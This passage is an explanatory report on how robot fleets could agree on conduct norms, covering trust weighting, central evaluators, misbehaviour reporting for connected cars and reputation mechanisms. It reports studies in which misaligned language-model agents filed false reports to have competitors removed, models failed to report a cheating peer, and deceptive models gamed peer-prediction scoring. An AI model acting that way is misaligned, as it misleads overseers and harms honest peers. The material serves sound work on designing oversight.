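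The split can grow from a modest difference. Suppose one agent gives the new action a 60% chance of being better and another gives it 30%. The first agent tries it and gets good results, which raise their beliefs to 88% and 45%. Both have moved in the right direction, but the gap has widened from 30 percentage points to 43, so the second agent will discount the first agent's next results even more.

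Lasting splits occurred only when agents far enough apart completely ignored each other's evidence. If they always kept a little trust, they eventually agreed, though agreement took two to three times as long as it did without discounting. This suggests that a robot's trust weight for a peer should never fall to zero.

But a minimum weight would restore the frozen meal robot's influence. If the medicine and linen robots kept a weight of just 0.001 per minute for it, they would first settle near 1.05 metres, then drift towards 0.3, reaching about 0.48 metres after 24 hours of contact. The fleet can split if robots ignore outliers completely, but always giving outliers some weight can lead the fleet to follow a broken robot. The equation treats a broken robot the same way as one that is right when all the others are wrong.

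### When distrust turns a message around

Shaw and colleagues cite Olsson's *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (2013) for the claim that Bayesian trust can lead to clusters. Olsson used a program called Laputa, in which agents exchange arguments about a yes-or-no question and update both their beliefs and their trust. When an argument contradicts an agent's belief, the agent trusts the sender less.

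Laputa also allows for sources that are usually wrong, so a message from a distrusted source counts as evidence for the opposite. In one run, two truthful agents both leaned towards the same answer but slightly distrusted each other. Each argued for that answer and took the other's argument as a reason to doubt it. The second agent soon switched to arguing for the opposite answer, which made the first more confident again, and they ended up certain of opposite answers.

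An agent can even come to distrust its own correct observations. If the meal robot strongly believed that 30 centimetres was fine and only weakly trusted its cameras, it might take repeated signs that patients were frightened as proof that the cameras were faulty.

Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018) tested Laputa much more widely. *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (Olsson, 2020) reports that they simulated 285 kinds of group, all of which polarised to some degree. Switching off trust updating slowed the polarisation but didn't stop it. Olsson attributes the polarisation to agents judging sources by what they already expect, combined with the possibility that a source is systematically wrong.

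The Waterloo robots should be less prone to this, because their trust weights can fall to zero but no lower. A distrusted robot would lose its influence but wouldn't push the others away from its standard. Laputa is therefore better evidence that trust can divide a group than of how often the Waterloo robots would split.

### Standards that cannot be averaged

Passing distance is a single number, so two distances can be averaged to give another, but many norms can't be combined this way. If one robot passes a patient on the left and another passes on the right, the average of their paths runs into the patient.

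Averaging neural networks causes a similar problem. One network might detect walking frames with its first internal unit and beds with its second, while another does the reverse. The two can behave identically, but averaging their weights would produce a network whose two units each respond partly to both objects. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) explains that training settles on one such arrangement by chance, and *REPAIR* (2022) reports that averaging separately trained networks typically increases error by a large amount.

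Engineers can reduce this problem by reordering the units of one network to match the other before averaging. In the experiments of *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), making the networks wide enough removed the need for reordering. Robots could also begin as copies of one trained model, but *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) cites evidence that random differences in later training can lead language models to solutions that don't average well. These studies measure only whether an averaged network still does its task, not whether robots that keep learning and averaging would converge on a norm.

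Shaw and colleagues recognise that the equation needs standards that can be subtracted from one another. When that isn't possible, they suggest that each robot broadcast what it did and in what situation, so that the others can learn from it as a new example. This avoids averaging the networks, but the robots then no longer follow the linear equation, which engineers have proved converges. Two robots could see the same examples and still behave differently in a situation new to both.

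The proof doesn't automatically cover the trust weights either. It requires every weight in use to stay above a fixed minimum and enough working links to keep the group connected. When weights depend on agreement, disagreement can weaken the links that would have resolved it. Shaw and colleagues write that convergence within a cluster is guaranteed for any agents that can learn from each other, but the mathematics they cite doesn't support a claim that strong. They also argue that agreement is enough for robots because nobody asks more of people, but this is a moral claim that doesn't follow from the equation.

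Only an experiment could show whether robots with learned models and changing trust would settle on a common norm, and Shaw and colleagues left that experiment for later. Before running it, they wanted ways to measure morally relevant factors, so that they could assemble a proper training set, and then a working version of the consistency checker.

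## What a central evaluator adds

If robots adjust only to one another, a bad shared standard can last indefinitely. A central evaluator can compare the robots' ratings with other evidence and with what people want. But it also makes mistakes, which can affect every robot at once.

In the corridor example, the evaluator did three jobs. As a *referee*, it decided whether the linen robot had rated the close pass correctly. As a *supervisor*, it gathered records of many passes and used them to work out a new distance for the whole fleet. As a *gatekeeper*, it approved that distance before any robot used it. These jobs require different knowledge and can go wrong in different ways, so a hospital could give them to different people or programs.

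| Role | What it must know | What happens if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referee: decides reported cases | The norm, and what happened in each case | Innocent robots get penalties, or breaches go unpunished |
| Supervisor: gathers local experience and sends back a common rule | How acts turned out in many different situations | A bad rule spreads to every robot that follows the supervisor |
| Gatekeeper: approves or rejects a changed standard | What the new standard would lead to, even in rare situations, and what people accept | A harmful standard goes into use, or a useful one doesn't |

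### How connected cars report each other

Engineers have specified a central evaluator in detail for cars that exchange radio messages. These cars broadcast their position and speed and warn each other of hazards, so a false message could make a driver brake unnecessarily. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), the European standard TS 103 759, describes how a car reports false messages to a central *misbehaviour authority*.

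Suppose a car broadcasts that it has broken down in the lane ahead, but the camera of the car behind shows an empty road. The report then goes through four steps:

1. The car behind checks the message. It looks for impossible values and for conflicts with the sender's earlier messages, the local map, its own sensors and messages from other cars.
2. If it decides to report the sender, it writes a report that contains the original message and names the checks that failed. Some checks also require sensor readings.
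3. It signs and encrypts the report and sends it when it has a connection, which may be at a charging station or on the owner's Wi-Fi at home.
4. The authority examines the evidence and decides on a response. It may revoke the sender's credentials, the digital certificates that lead other cars to accept its messages.

Every message carries its sender's signature, so the authority can prove who sent it. If a car reports a speed of 900 kilometres an hour, the message alone shows that something is wrong. But if the report conflicts only with another car's camera, the authority has to rely on that camera. Most evidence about conduct on a ward would be of this weaker kind, because the medicine robot never sends a signed message reporting that it crowded a patient. The evaluator needs the linen robot's recording or another source, such as the ceiling camera.

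The system is also limited to checking messages. ETSI defines misbehaviour as sending false, misleading or unauthorised information, intentionally or not. The system wouldn't report a car that tailgates while truthfully broadcasting its position and speed, nor does it learn what other drivers find rude. A hospital could borrow the way this system handles evidence, but it would need another source for its norms.

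### Why most flags could be wrong

A referee that examined every act would have trouble even with fairly accurate checks, because breaches are rare. Say the robots on a ward perform 1,000 acts, of which 2% are breaches. The evaluator catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the other acts:

- breaches flagged = 0.9 × 20 = 18
- acceptable acts flagged = 0.05 × 980 = 49
- share of flagged acts that are breaches = 18 ÷ (18 + 49), or about 27%

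Nearly three-quarters of the flagged acts were acceptable. Catching every breach would raise the share of correct flags only to 29%, but cutting false flags from 5% to 1% of acceptable acts would raise it to 65%. The share also falls as the robots behave better, and would be about 3.5% if only 0.2% of acts were breaches.

An error rate of 5% is not especially pessimistic. In *IPEK*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026) simulated a central authority that combines vehicles' ratings of one another and revokes vehicles it distrusts. With attackers making up at most a quarter of the vehicles, the false positive rate was between 0.9% and 15.5%, depending on the attack. The new method accused fewer honest vehicles than two other methods, which had false positive rates of 7.8% to 49.7% and 26.0% to 41.4%, but it took longer to detect attackers than one of them.

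Peer evaluation can help by doing the first check. Suppose the robots flag the 67 acts and the evaluator re-examines only those, with the same accuracy. If its errors are independent of theirs, it confirms about 16 of the 18 breaches and wrongly confirms two or three of the 49 acceptable acts. About 87% of the confirmed cases are then real breaches, although the two checks together miss almost four of the original 20. The evaluator could also give more weight to reports from robots whose earlier reports proved correct.

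The assumption of independence matters because an evaluator that judges from the same blocked camera as the reporting robot will tend to repeat that robot's mistake. The second check is useful mainly when the evaluator has new evidence, such as the medicine robot's log.

### Choosing a penalty and making it work

Since even a careful referee will sometimes be wrong, it needs milder responses than exclusion. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024), a white paper from an industry association for connected cars, describes a range of responses. The authority can keep watching the car, update its software or hardware, stop issuing it new certificates, or revoke some or all of its existing ones. Doing nothing may be best when other cars can easily filter out the faulty messages.

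However, 5GAA found that nobody had specified when to use each remedy, and it warned that inconsistent decisions could be unfair. A hospital would need such rules too. If a robot crowds patients because its camera is misaligned, it should be repaired, but if it correctly followed a bad standard, the standard should be changed.

Penalties can also be slow to take effect. *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) compares the two main approaches. Under the US design, the authority sends all cars a list of revoked certificates. These lists grow long and take time to check. Under the European design, cars use temporary certificates, or pseudonyms, and the authority refuses to issue new ones to an offender. The offender can keep using the pseudonyms it already has until they expire, which can take weeks.

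Scopelliti and colleagues propose that the authority instead broadcast an order telling a secure component inside the offending car to delete the car's credentials. In earlier versions of this idea, the component also deleted them if it received no messages from the authority for a long time. But an attacker could defeat this safeguard by blocking the orders and letting routine messages through. The new design guarantees a maximum time to revocation even if an attacker delays or drops the orders, and it worked in tests with simulated network faults.

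Revocation stops other cars from accepting a car's messages, but the car can still drive. A hospital would probably want to stop the robot itself. It could use a similar order and also require robots to stop after losing contact for too long, but a network failure might then stop robots throughout the ward.

Neighbours can respond faster than any central body. *CATS* (2025) describes a simulation of traffic in Berlin and Boston with an average of more than 27,000 vehicles at a time. Some misbehaving vehicles took a long time to be banned, but other vehicles could meanwhile treat them as untrusted or rely on what most vehicles reported. Similarly, the linen robot in the corridor could immediately give the medicine robot more room while the evaluator took a day to decide the case.

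### How much of this is in use

Few cars have the necessary radios yet. About 344,000 of the passenger cars delivered in China in the first half of 2026, or 4%, had a cellular version as standard, according to *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X*, a Chinese newspaper report (范, 2026). A draft Chinese standard would require the radios in new commercial vehicles 25 months after it takes effect, and India plans to require them in all motor vehicles from October 2028. But a car with a radio doesn't necessarily report misbehaviour, and there may be no authority to read its reports.

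Europe has a reporting standard and a common system for issuing certificates. But according to the 2026 edition of the ETSI standard, the 2018 EU certificate policy it cites left the requirements for misbehaviour reporting to a later version. CEDR's *Operation of Public Key Infrastructures*, a study for European road authorities, describes three levels of the certificate system: testing, operation with some exceptions to the rules, and full compliance. The European Commission's website for its lists of trusted certificate issuers still carries a notice that it is a pilot. In Finland, Traficom (2025) found that the commercial central stations it examined did not yet fully comply with the EU's security and certificate policies.

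The United States relies on the Security Credential Management System, which USDOT's *V2X Security factsheet* presents as the way to make messages trustworthy. The company ISS offers a misbehaviour authority for this system as a service. But 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) reported that neither the United States nor Canada had a common certificate policy, and that the policies some providers had written for themselves were incomplete. The security part of ITE's *Connected Intersections Implementation Guide* (2026) was still a proposed draft in January 2026.

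Many of the supporting systems around a central evaluator are still being developed, even for checking messages. An evaluator of acceptable robot behaviour would need similar systems and a way to learn the norms.

### Supervisors that turn experience into rules

Simulated agents have learned common rules from supervisors. Yu and colleagues proposed a two-level design in which agents report their experience to supervisors and receive guidance. *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* extends this design. In these simulations, agents repeatedly play simple games in pairs, and a norm is a pattern of actions that benefits both players and is followed by the whole population. Nobody sanctions anyone, so these norms are closer to conventions, such as driving on one side of the road.

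Each round of the extended design works like this:

1. Every agent plays a game with a neighbour and tells its supervisor its role, its action and its reward.
2. The supervisor scores each action by the rewards it brought, with extra credit for its highest reward if agents received it often. It then shifts its scores towards those of another supervisor.
3. It standardises the scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.
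4. It forbids any action whose standardised score is below −0.5. It recommends actions with positive scores and discourages the rest.
5. The agents combine this advice with their own experience and choose their next actions.

In one experiment, 100 agents interacted in pairs, each choosing one of six actions. Four actions were risky. Two agents earned 10 points each if they chose the same risky action, but lost 30 each if they chose different risky ones. The other two actions were safer. Two agents earned 7 points each if they chose the same safe action, and lost nothing if their choices differed and at least one was safe. Agents without supervisors settled on a safe action, as did agents in the design by Yu and colleagues. Agents in the extended design reached a norm worth 10 points.

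The agents needed about 140 rounds to reach the best norm, whether each had 2 neighbours or 99. They failed to reach it if either the supervisors or the extra credit for high rewards was removed. These results are encouraging for a fleet stuck in a mediocre habit that is risky for any one robot to change.

The earlier design also failed when a norm required two agents to do different things, because its supervisors ignored the agents' roles. For example, if two robots arrive at a lift together, one has to enter and the other has to wait, so the instruction "enter" is useful to only one of them.

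On a real ward, standardised scores can turn a small difference into a ban. If passing on the left scores 10 and passing on the right scores 9.9, the average is 9.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the standardised scores are +1 and −1, and the supervisor forbids passing on the right. With only two actions, any difference leads to a ban on the lower-scoring one. That is useful when the agents have to agree on something quickly, but robots that keep left to reach their charger would get a rule against keeping right. Once they obeyed it, they would stop sending evidence about passing on the right.

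As with the signals in PED-DQN, a patient's discomfort would count only if the hospital had built it into the robots' rewards.

### One supervisor or several

A supervisor doesn't have to oversee the whole fleet. In the experiment with 100 agents, the population found a norm faster when each supervisor oversaw more agents, but the benefit levelled off at about 15 agents per supervisor. Putting all 100 under one supervisor was no better. When some supervisors stopped working, the population still settled on a norm, but more slowly.

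A supervisor that keeps working with a wrong standard is more dangerous than one that stops working. In a test with 500 agents in 20 groups, some agents always chose the same action. They swayed the population faster as supervisors than as ordinary agents, because supervisors also passed their preference down as advice. A hospital would notice a failed server quickly, but it might take months to notice a supervisor that kept recommending 50 centimetres.

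A single central authority makes either kind of failure more serious. In her simulation, Abasıkeleş-Turgut assumes that the authority is trustworthy, has unlimited resources and is always reachable. ETSI allows for several misbehaviour authorities, which would reduce the dependence on any one. Robots could also keep working to the last approved standard during an outage, although they would stop learning until the evaluator returned.

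### How small errors add up

A central evaluator has to decide whether a new rule is good enough before robots use it. Vehicle approval authorities already do something similar. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a proposal under which an authority could not approve a vehicle type unless it had itself certified the required cyber security management system. That check covers paperwork, but an evaluator on a ward would have to test conduct, for example by replaying recorded passes under the new rule and adding rare cases, such as a patient on crutches.

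A central evaluator also needs a fixed reference to compare each new standard with. Suppose that errors in the robots' ratings shorten the fleet's passing distance by 1 centimetre in every round of learning. An evaluator that compares each version only with the previous one would approve each change because it is trivial. Starting from 80 centimetres, the distance would be back to 55 after 25 rounds and reach zero after 80. Only a collision or a complaint would stop the decline, because the errors set no lower limit.

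A *human anchor* prevents this. It is a standard that people set or check, and the system repeatedly pulls the robots' learned standard towards it. Say the anchor is 80 centimetres, and each round closes 5% of the gap between the robots' distance and the anchor before the new error arrives. Then:

new gap = 0.95 × old gap + 1

The gap is 8 centimetres after 10 rounds and 18.5 after 50, but it never exceeds 20. At 20 centimetres, the pull is 5% of the gap, or 1 centimetre, which cancels the error from each round. In general, the gap settles at the error per round divided by the strength of the pull.

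The robots would therefore pass at 60 centimetres, which may still be too close for someone with a walking frame. Each round would have to close 20% of the gap to hold it at 5 centimetres. A gatekeeper could also reject any distance below 75 centimetres outright, which would be simpler and easier to explain to the staff.

A strong pull toward the anchor also limits changes for the better. Suppose patients on one ward need a distance of 100 centimetres, but the anchor is 80. If each round the robots' experience closes 5% of the gap to 100 and the anchor closes 5% of the gap to 80, the distance settles at 90. People therefore have to revisit the anchor when the evidence keeps favouring a different distance.

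The agents with a fixed action give some idea of how an anchor would work in a network. When a few of them were present from the start, the population became more likely to adopt their action. Changing an established norm required more of them and failed when there were many possible actions. A hospital would probably do better to put its anchor in place before the robots settle into habits. In these tests the fixed action gave the same reward as the norm it competed with, so they don't show whether a few agents could also spread a worse action. But *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* reviews earlier work by Franks and colleagues, who found that the emergence of conventions was fragile when faulty or malicious agents promoted poor ones.

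Review also takes time. If the fleet makes five close passes a day and a committee spends two weeks considering the new 80-centimetre standard, patients will experience 70 more close passes. The gatekeeper could let robots adopt a more cautious standard immediately and require prior approval only for a less cautious one. But it isn't always obvious which standard is more cautious, because a wider pass is gentler on the patient but may block a nurse pushing a bed.

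### Privacy and knowledge of the ward

The evaluator needs detailed records to do any of these jobs, and records of movement reveal a lot about people. CEDR warns that location data alone can identify a road user through regular travel patterns. ETSI therefore requires reports to use temporary identities that the misbehaviour authority can't link to a car's permanent identity. According to ISO/TC 204, an international standards committee, the US design divides functions among several bodies so that no single body can track people.

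Hiding a robot's identity would do little to protect privacy on a ward, because the patient in the recording is the one who needs protection. It would also make it harder for the evaluator to notice that the same robot had crowded five patients. The robots could instead send only the distance, the speed and whether the patient stopped, and keep the video for a few days in case the evaluator needed it. But with less video, the evaluator would find it harder to tell why a patient stopped.

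Even with good records, a central evaluator may not understand a particular ward. It might mistake patients' frequent halts for fear when they were stopping to practise turning with a physiotherapist. The nurses would know this, and a robot that had worked there for a year might have learned that halts are normal on Tuesday mornings.

Giving each ward its own supervisor would preserve some of this knowledge, but only if the wards had fairly little contact with each other. In another simulation of the hierarchical design, two groups of 100 agents could each develop their own norm when less than about 20% of their interactions were with the other group. Above that level, both groups adopted the same norm. Delivery robots cross between wards all day, so if a children's ward needed its own passing distance, someone would have to write it into the standard as an exception.

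## False reports and the reliability of raters

An evaluator that acts on robots' reports gives each robot a possible way to get rid of a rival. Suppose the three delivery robots could carry any load and the hospital paid their makers per delivery. With 90 deliveries a day, each robot would make 30. If the evaluator excluded one of them for a day, the other two would make 45 each. A *false report*, meaning a report of a breach that did not happen, could therefore be worth 15 deliveries to the robot that sends it:

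expected gain = p × 15 − (1 − p) × penalty

Here p is the chance that the evaluator believes the report, and the penalty is what the robot loses if the evaluator rejects it. Without a penalty, the robot gains on average from false reports, however small p is. If p is 0.1, a penalty of two deliveries is enough to make it lose on average, because the expected gain is 1.5 deliveries and the expected loss is 1.8.

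The penalty also applies to honest reports that the evaluator wrongly rejects. If the robots went back to carrying separate loads, the linen robot would gain nothing by reporting a close pass, and the penalty would give it a good reason not to report one.

### Agents that reported their competitors

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested whether software agents would misuse reports in this way. The agents were language models in three simulated environments:

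- **Marketing:** 16 to 64 agents each advertised a product, and 64 simulated users voted for the posts they liked best.
- **Chatbots:** 16 to 64 agents met in pairs and answered the same request, and five simulated users picked the better answer.
- **Fishery:** 4 to 20 agents chose how many fish to take from a shared lake. The stock partly grew back after each round, but the fishery collapsed if fewer than 100 of the original 3,000 fish were left.

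Every agent received written norms, such as a ban on deceptive claims in advertisements, and could report any other agent. An agent that the platform removed earned nothing for the rest of the run. Half of the agents in each group were misaligned. Runs lasted up to 15 rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt repeated each one from eight random starting points (seeds).

They tested four kinds of misaligned agent in each of three environments, which made 12 settings. One kind had no instruction to misuse reports, and the other three were openly aggressive to different degrees.

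At first, the platform removed any agent that another agent reported. In the marketing and chatbot environments, misaligned agents misused reports even without being told to. Their reports were false much more often than the good agents' reports, and the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. One agent wrote that it would report another because a post about a speaker might draw customers away.

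In the fishery, the same kind of agent mostly reported real breaches. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to incentives. A marketing agent gains when any competitor is removed, honest or not, whereas a fishing agent gains most when the one removed is emptying the lake. Luck is a poor explanation, because the judge found breaches by about 55% of the agents in both the chatbot and fishery environments, so random accusations should have been about equally accurate in both. But breaches were also easier to see in the fishery, where every agent could see the others' catches.

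The incentives did not restrain the openly aggressive agents. They made far more false reports in the fishery, and most agents were gone within three rounds.

The number of competitors made no clear difference, although an agent should gain much more from removing one of 3 rivals than one of 63. Perhaps the agents misused reports whenever they could, or were not sophisticated enough to adjust. Either way, a hospital could not rely on the size of its fleet to prevent the misuse.

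### Five ways to handle a report

Removing every reported agent was the simplest of five mechanisms that Ye and Steinhardt compared. They call it Naive.

The next, Checked, sends each report to a *verifier*, a program that decides whether the reported act broke a norm. Here it was a small language model that read the norms, the reporter's reason and the accused agent's actions over the last three rounds. It output 0 for no breach, 0.5 for uncertain or 1 for a clear breach, and only a 1 led to removal. Checking takes more computation as reports increase, and a false reporter can try again. If the verifier wrongly confirmed 5% of false reports, independently each time, an agent that accused the same rival in all 15 rounds would have a 54% chance of getting it removed.

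Backfire removes the reporter when the verifier rejects its report. That stops an agent from making repeated false reports, but one mistake is enough to remove an honest agent. If the verifier rejected an average of one in 50 of a robot's reports, the robot would have a 45% chance of being removed by its thirtieth report.

RepVote instead keeps a running estimate of each agent's *rater reliability*, which is how often its reports prove correct:

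reliability = (α + v) ÷ (α + β + v + f)

where v is the number of reports that the verifier accepted and f the number it rejected. Ye and Steinhardt set α to 2 and β to 1, as if every agent started with two accepted reports and one rejected. A new agent's reliability is therefore 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.

Each report adds the reporter's reliability to a suspicion score for the accused agent. The verifier checks the case only when the score reaches 0.67. One report from a new agent is enough, but a report from an agent with a poor record needs support from further reports. After the check, the reliability of every agent that contributed goes up or down, and the suspicion score returns to zero.

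An agent can exploit this rule by mixing false reports with real ones. Its reliability stays above 0.67 in the long run as long as fewer than a third of its reports are false. EscRepVote makes each further false report more expensive:

reliability = (α + v) ÷ (α + β + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

With k at 3, the first rejected report counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine. Take an agent with one accepted and two rejected reports:

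- symmetric rule = (2 + 1) ÷ (3 + 1 + 2) = 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50
- escalating rule = (2 + 1) ÷ (3 + 1 + 3 × (1 + 2)) = 3 ÷ 13, or about 0.23

Two reports from agents at 0.50 would trigger a check, as would three from agents at 0.23. To get back to 0.67 under the escalating rule, an agent needs 6 accepted reports after one rejection, 18 after two and 36 after three. Out of 300 reports, an agent could therefore make 100 false ones under the symmetric rule without falling below 0.67, but only 9 under the escalating rule.

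Multiplying every rejection by the same factor would not be enough. With a factor of 3, an agent half of whose reports were false would settle at a reliability of 0.25, however many reports it filed.

### How well the mechanisms worked

Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each mechanism separated agents that broke the norms from agents that didn't. After each round they plotted the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed. They divided the area under this curve by the area that random removal would give over the same range. A score of 1 is no better than chance. If a mechanism removes both groups at a steady pace and ends with 40% of violators and 10% of compliant agents gone, its score is 40 ÷ 10, or 4.

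The score doesn't show how many violators are left. A mechanism that removed 4% of violators and 1% of compliant agents would also score 4. A hospital would want to know both figures.

The first three columns of scores are for misaligned agents without an instruction to misuse reports. The last two cover all 12 settings.

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
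| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and missed second place by 0.01 in the other. Its highest score is the second lowest in the table, so its advantage is that it never did badly.

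Backfire did best in five of the six settings where the agents were most intent on abusing reports, because those agents kept getting themselves removed. It also had the worst score of all, 0.72, worse than random removal. When false reports are less common, honest mistakes make up more of the rejected reports that Backfire punishes. The measure may be a little unfair to Backfire, though, because the advertising norms didn't mention false reports. Removing a persistent false accuser with honest advertisements would therefore count as an error.

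Across settings, EscRepVote used 0.63 to 1.71 times as much of the verifier's computing as Checked, and it used less than Checked in 8 of them. For Backfire, the range was 0.14 to 1.97 times.

Small differences between scores probably don't mean much. In a side test with four seeds instead of eight, EscRepVote scored 3.40 in the first marketing setting, compared with 2.76 in the main test. The side test also tried other values of k. The best value was 3 in six of nine settings and never 1, but scores went up and down as k increased.

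### Where a hospital would differ

Ye and Steinhardt gave the agents in these simulations written norms, so the agents did not have to learn any. The verifier had the same text and could read each advertisement in full. On a ward, the robots would still be learning what patients object to, and the verifier might have only a recording in which a parked bed blocks the view.

The judge that decided afterwards which agents had broken a norm was also a language model. It agreed with a more expensive model on 81% to 89% of agents. Most of the disagreements were breaches that only the more expensive model found, so some reports that counted as false may have been accurate. People did not determine which model was right.

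Agents were also either good or bad, in equal numbers. A delivery robot is more likely to rate some things well and others poorly. It might report blocked corridors accurately but be unable to recognise a walking frame, and a single reliability score would mix the two. Breaches should be much rarer on a ward than in these groups, so a larger share of confirmed reports would be wrong.

The runs were probably too short to show another problem with the escalating rule. Ye and Steinhardt prove that reliability falls towards zero for any agent that keeps making false reports at a steady rate, however low. They present this as protection against abuse, but the formula treats honest errors the same way. Here is what would happen to an honest robot with 5% of its reports rejected:

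| Reports filed | Rejected | Symmetric rule | Escalating rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The robot is no less accurate after 1,000 reports than after 20. A hospital could count only the latest 100 reports, which would keep this robot just above 0.67. That would also let a dishonest robot recover and start again, but a hospital that runs robots for years would probably have to accept this.

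### An honest robot that is ahead of the rule

A reliability score measures agreement with the verifier, which is a problem when the verifier's norm needs to change. In the corridor, a verifier applying the old 50-centimetre standard would have rejected the linen robot's report of the 55-centimetre pass. Under Backfire, the hospital would then have removed the linen robot. Under the escalating rule, a new robot's reliability would drop to 0.33 after one rejected report, 0.17 after two and 0.10 after three.

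If the linen robot had reported all 20 of the halts that led to the new standard and the verifier had rejected them, each rejection would have made the robot's reports count for less, even though the halts were evidence for a better standard. The robot would then have needed 1,260 accepted reports to get back to 0.67.

Using the group as the verifier doesn't solve this. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023), 24 physical robots estimated how much of a floor was white. Each robot spent tokens to send an estimate and earned tokens if the estimate wasn't an outlier. With nine faulty robots that always reported no white tiles, the group's median error stayed below 2.2%, because the faulty robots ran out of tokens. This works well for floor tiles, which look the same to every working robot. But if only one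 robot could recognise a walking frame, its correct reports would also be outliers, and it would run out of tokens too.

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design with a similar weakness. Each agent keeps one score for how well a peer behaves and another for how far to trust that peer's reports. The second score is a form of belief-based trust, so the first robot to report a problem would tend to lose trust.

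Robots could avoid all these penalties by reporting nothing, and none of the reliability formulas counts a breach that a robot saw and ignored. Some language models already rarely report their peers' breaches. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked alongside a peer that cheated. Two Claude models mentioned the cheating in at least 86.7% of their final reports, while the other models did so in 0% to 20%. Telling agents to expect an auditor made little difference. Ye and Steinhardt suggest occasionally requiring an agent to review a randomly chosen peer, so that a failure to report would at least be visible.

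A better verifier would check separately whether the event happened and whether it broke the current norm. Only a report of something that didn't happen should reduce a robot's reliability score. If the linen robot correctly reports a 55-centimetre pass and a patient's halt, the verifier can reject the complaint, leave the robot's score alone and send the case to the nurse who reviews the standard. When the standard changes, the evaluator can also credit the robots that reported the problem earlier.

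Competitors could exploit this by sending the nurse a stream of true but trivial complaints. A limit on how many cases each robot can send for review would help.

### Paying for reports that predict other reports

Some breaches have no verifier, for example when no camera covered the corridor and the patient can't say what happened. Economists have studied a similar problem with product reviews. A website could pay reviewers for agreeing with each other, but then a reviewer with an unusual experience would earn more by hiding it.

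Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed *peer prediction*, which pays for a report according to how well it predicts another rater's report. Applied to two robots that watched the same pass, it works like this:

1. The linen robot reports whether the pass was acceptable.
2. A program uses that report to calculate the probability of each report the meal robot might make.
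3. The linen robot's score is the logarithm of the probability given to the meal robot's actual report.

Suppose that half of all passes are considerate, and that robots judge a considerate pass acceptable 85% of the time and an inconsiderate one 45% of the time. These numbers come from Miller and colleagues' example, applied here to the ward. If the linen robot finds a pass unacceptable, there is a 54% chance that the meal robot found it acceptable. Paying robots for agreement would therefore reward the linen robot for falsely reporting the pass as acceptable. With peer prediction, an honest report scores −0.69 on average and a dishonest one −0.75. The program can add a constant to make the payments positive.

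Honesty is the best choice here only if the linen robot expects the meal robot to be honest too. The advantage of honesty is also small, because a robot that found a pass acceptable and falsely reported a breach would lose only about 0.06 points on average. If removing a rival were worth 15 points, the hospital would have to multiply the payments by more than 200 to outweigh that gain. Miller and colleagues suggest raising payments to overcome conflicts of interest, but that requires knowing how large the conflict is.

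Raters can also coordinate on something irrelevant. If every robot called every pass on the right unacceptable, their reports would predict one another perfectly even if none of them looked at the patient. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that when raters share an easy cue like this, a general scheme based only on their reports can't guarantee that honest reporting earns the most. People did something similar in an experiment described in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024). They quickly settled on untruthful reports that paid more, and they were more truthful without the payments.

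Peer prediction has had some success with language models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used it to score the answers that groups of four models gave to exam questions. A single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but with one of the two scoring models they tested, deception brought higher scores than honesty once half the group was deceptive. Coalitions of raters also endanger plain ratings. In simulations in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), pooled ratings failed suddenly once honest raters lost their majority. The peer prediction scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities. Judging whether a robot crowded someone is probably closer to the humanities. Because the models were only answering questions, they also had no rival to remove.

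Occasional checks by a trusted person are often a better option. Gao and colleagues analysed a scheme that compares a random share of reports with a trusted evaluation and pays a fixed amount for the rest. Honest reporting is then each rater's best choice whatever the others do, and the scheme needs fewer trusted evaluations than the peer-prediction methods they compared it with. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) points out that peer prediction may still save money when the truth is expensive to obtain.

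Nurses on the ward could check one report in 50, although they would have to be in the corridor or have a recording. Their checks would also help the robot that is ahead of the rule. Peer prediction can't reward its report if the other robots don't notice walking frames, because the report then doesn't help predict theirs. A nurse who saw the patient stop could confirm the report.

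## When the raters make the same mistake

Many ratings are strong evidence only if the robots that send them make errors independently. A reliability score can identify a robot that errs more often than the rest, but it can't detect a mistake that every robot makes, because their ratings still agree.

Take five robots that each judge a pass correctly 80% of the time, and an evaluator that goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of the robots are:

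- exactly three right = 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205
- exactly four right = 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410
- all five right = 0.8⁵ = 0.328

If five robots are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If they run copies of one program and always err together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single robot.

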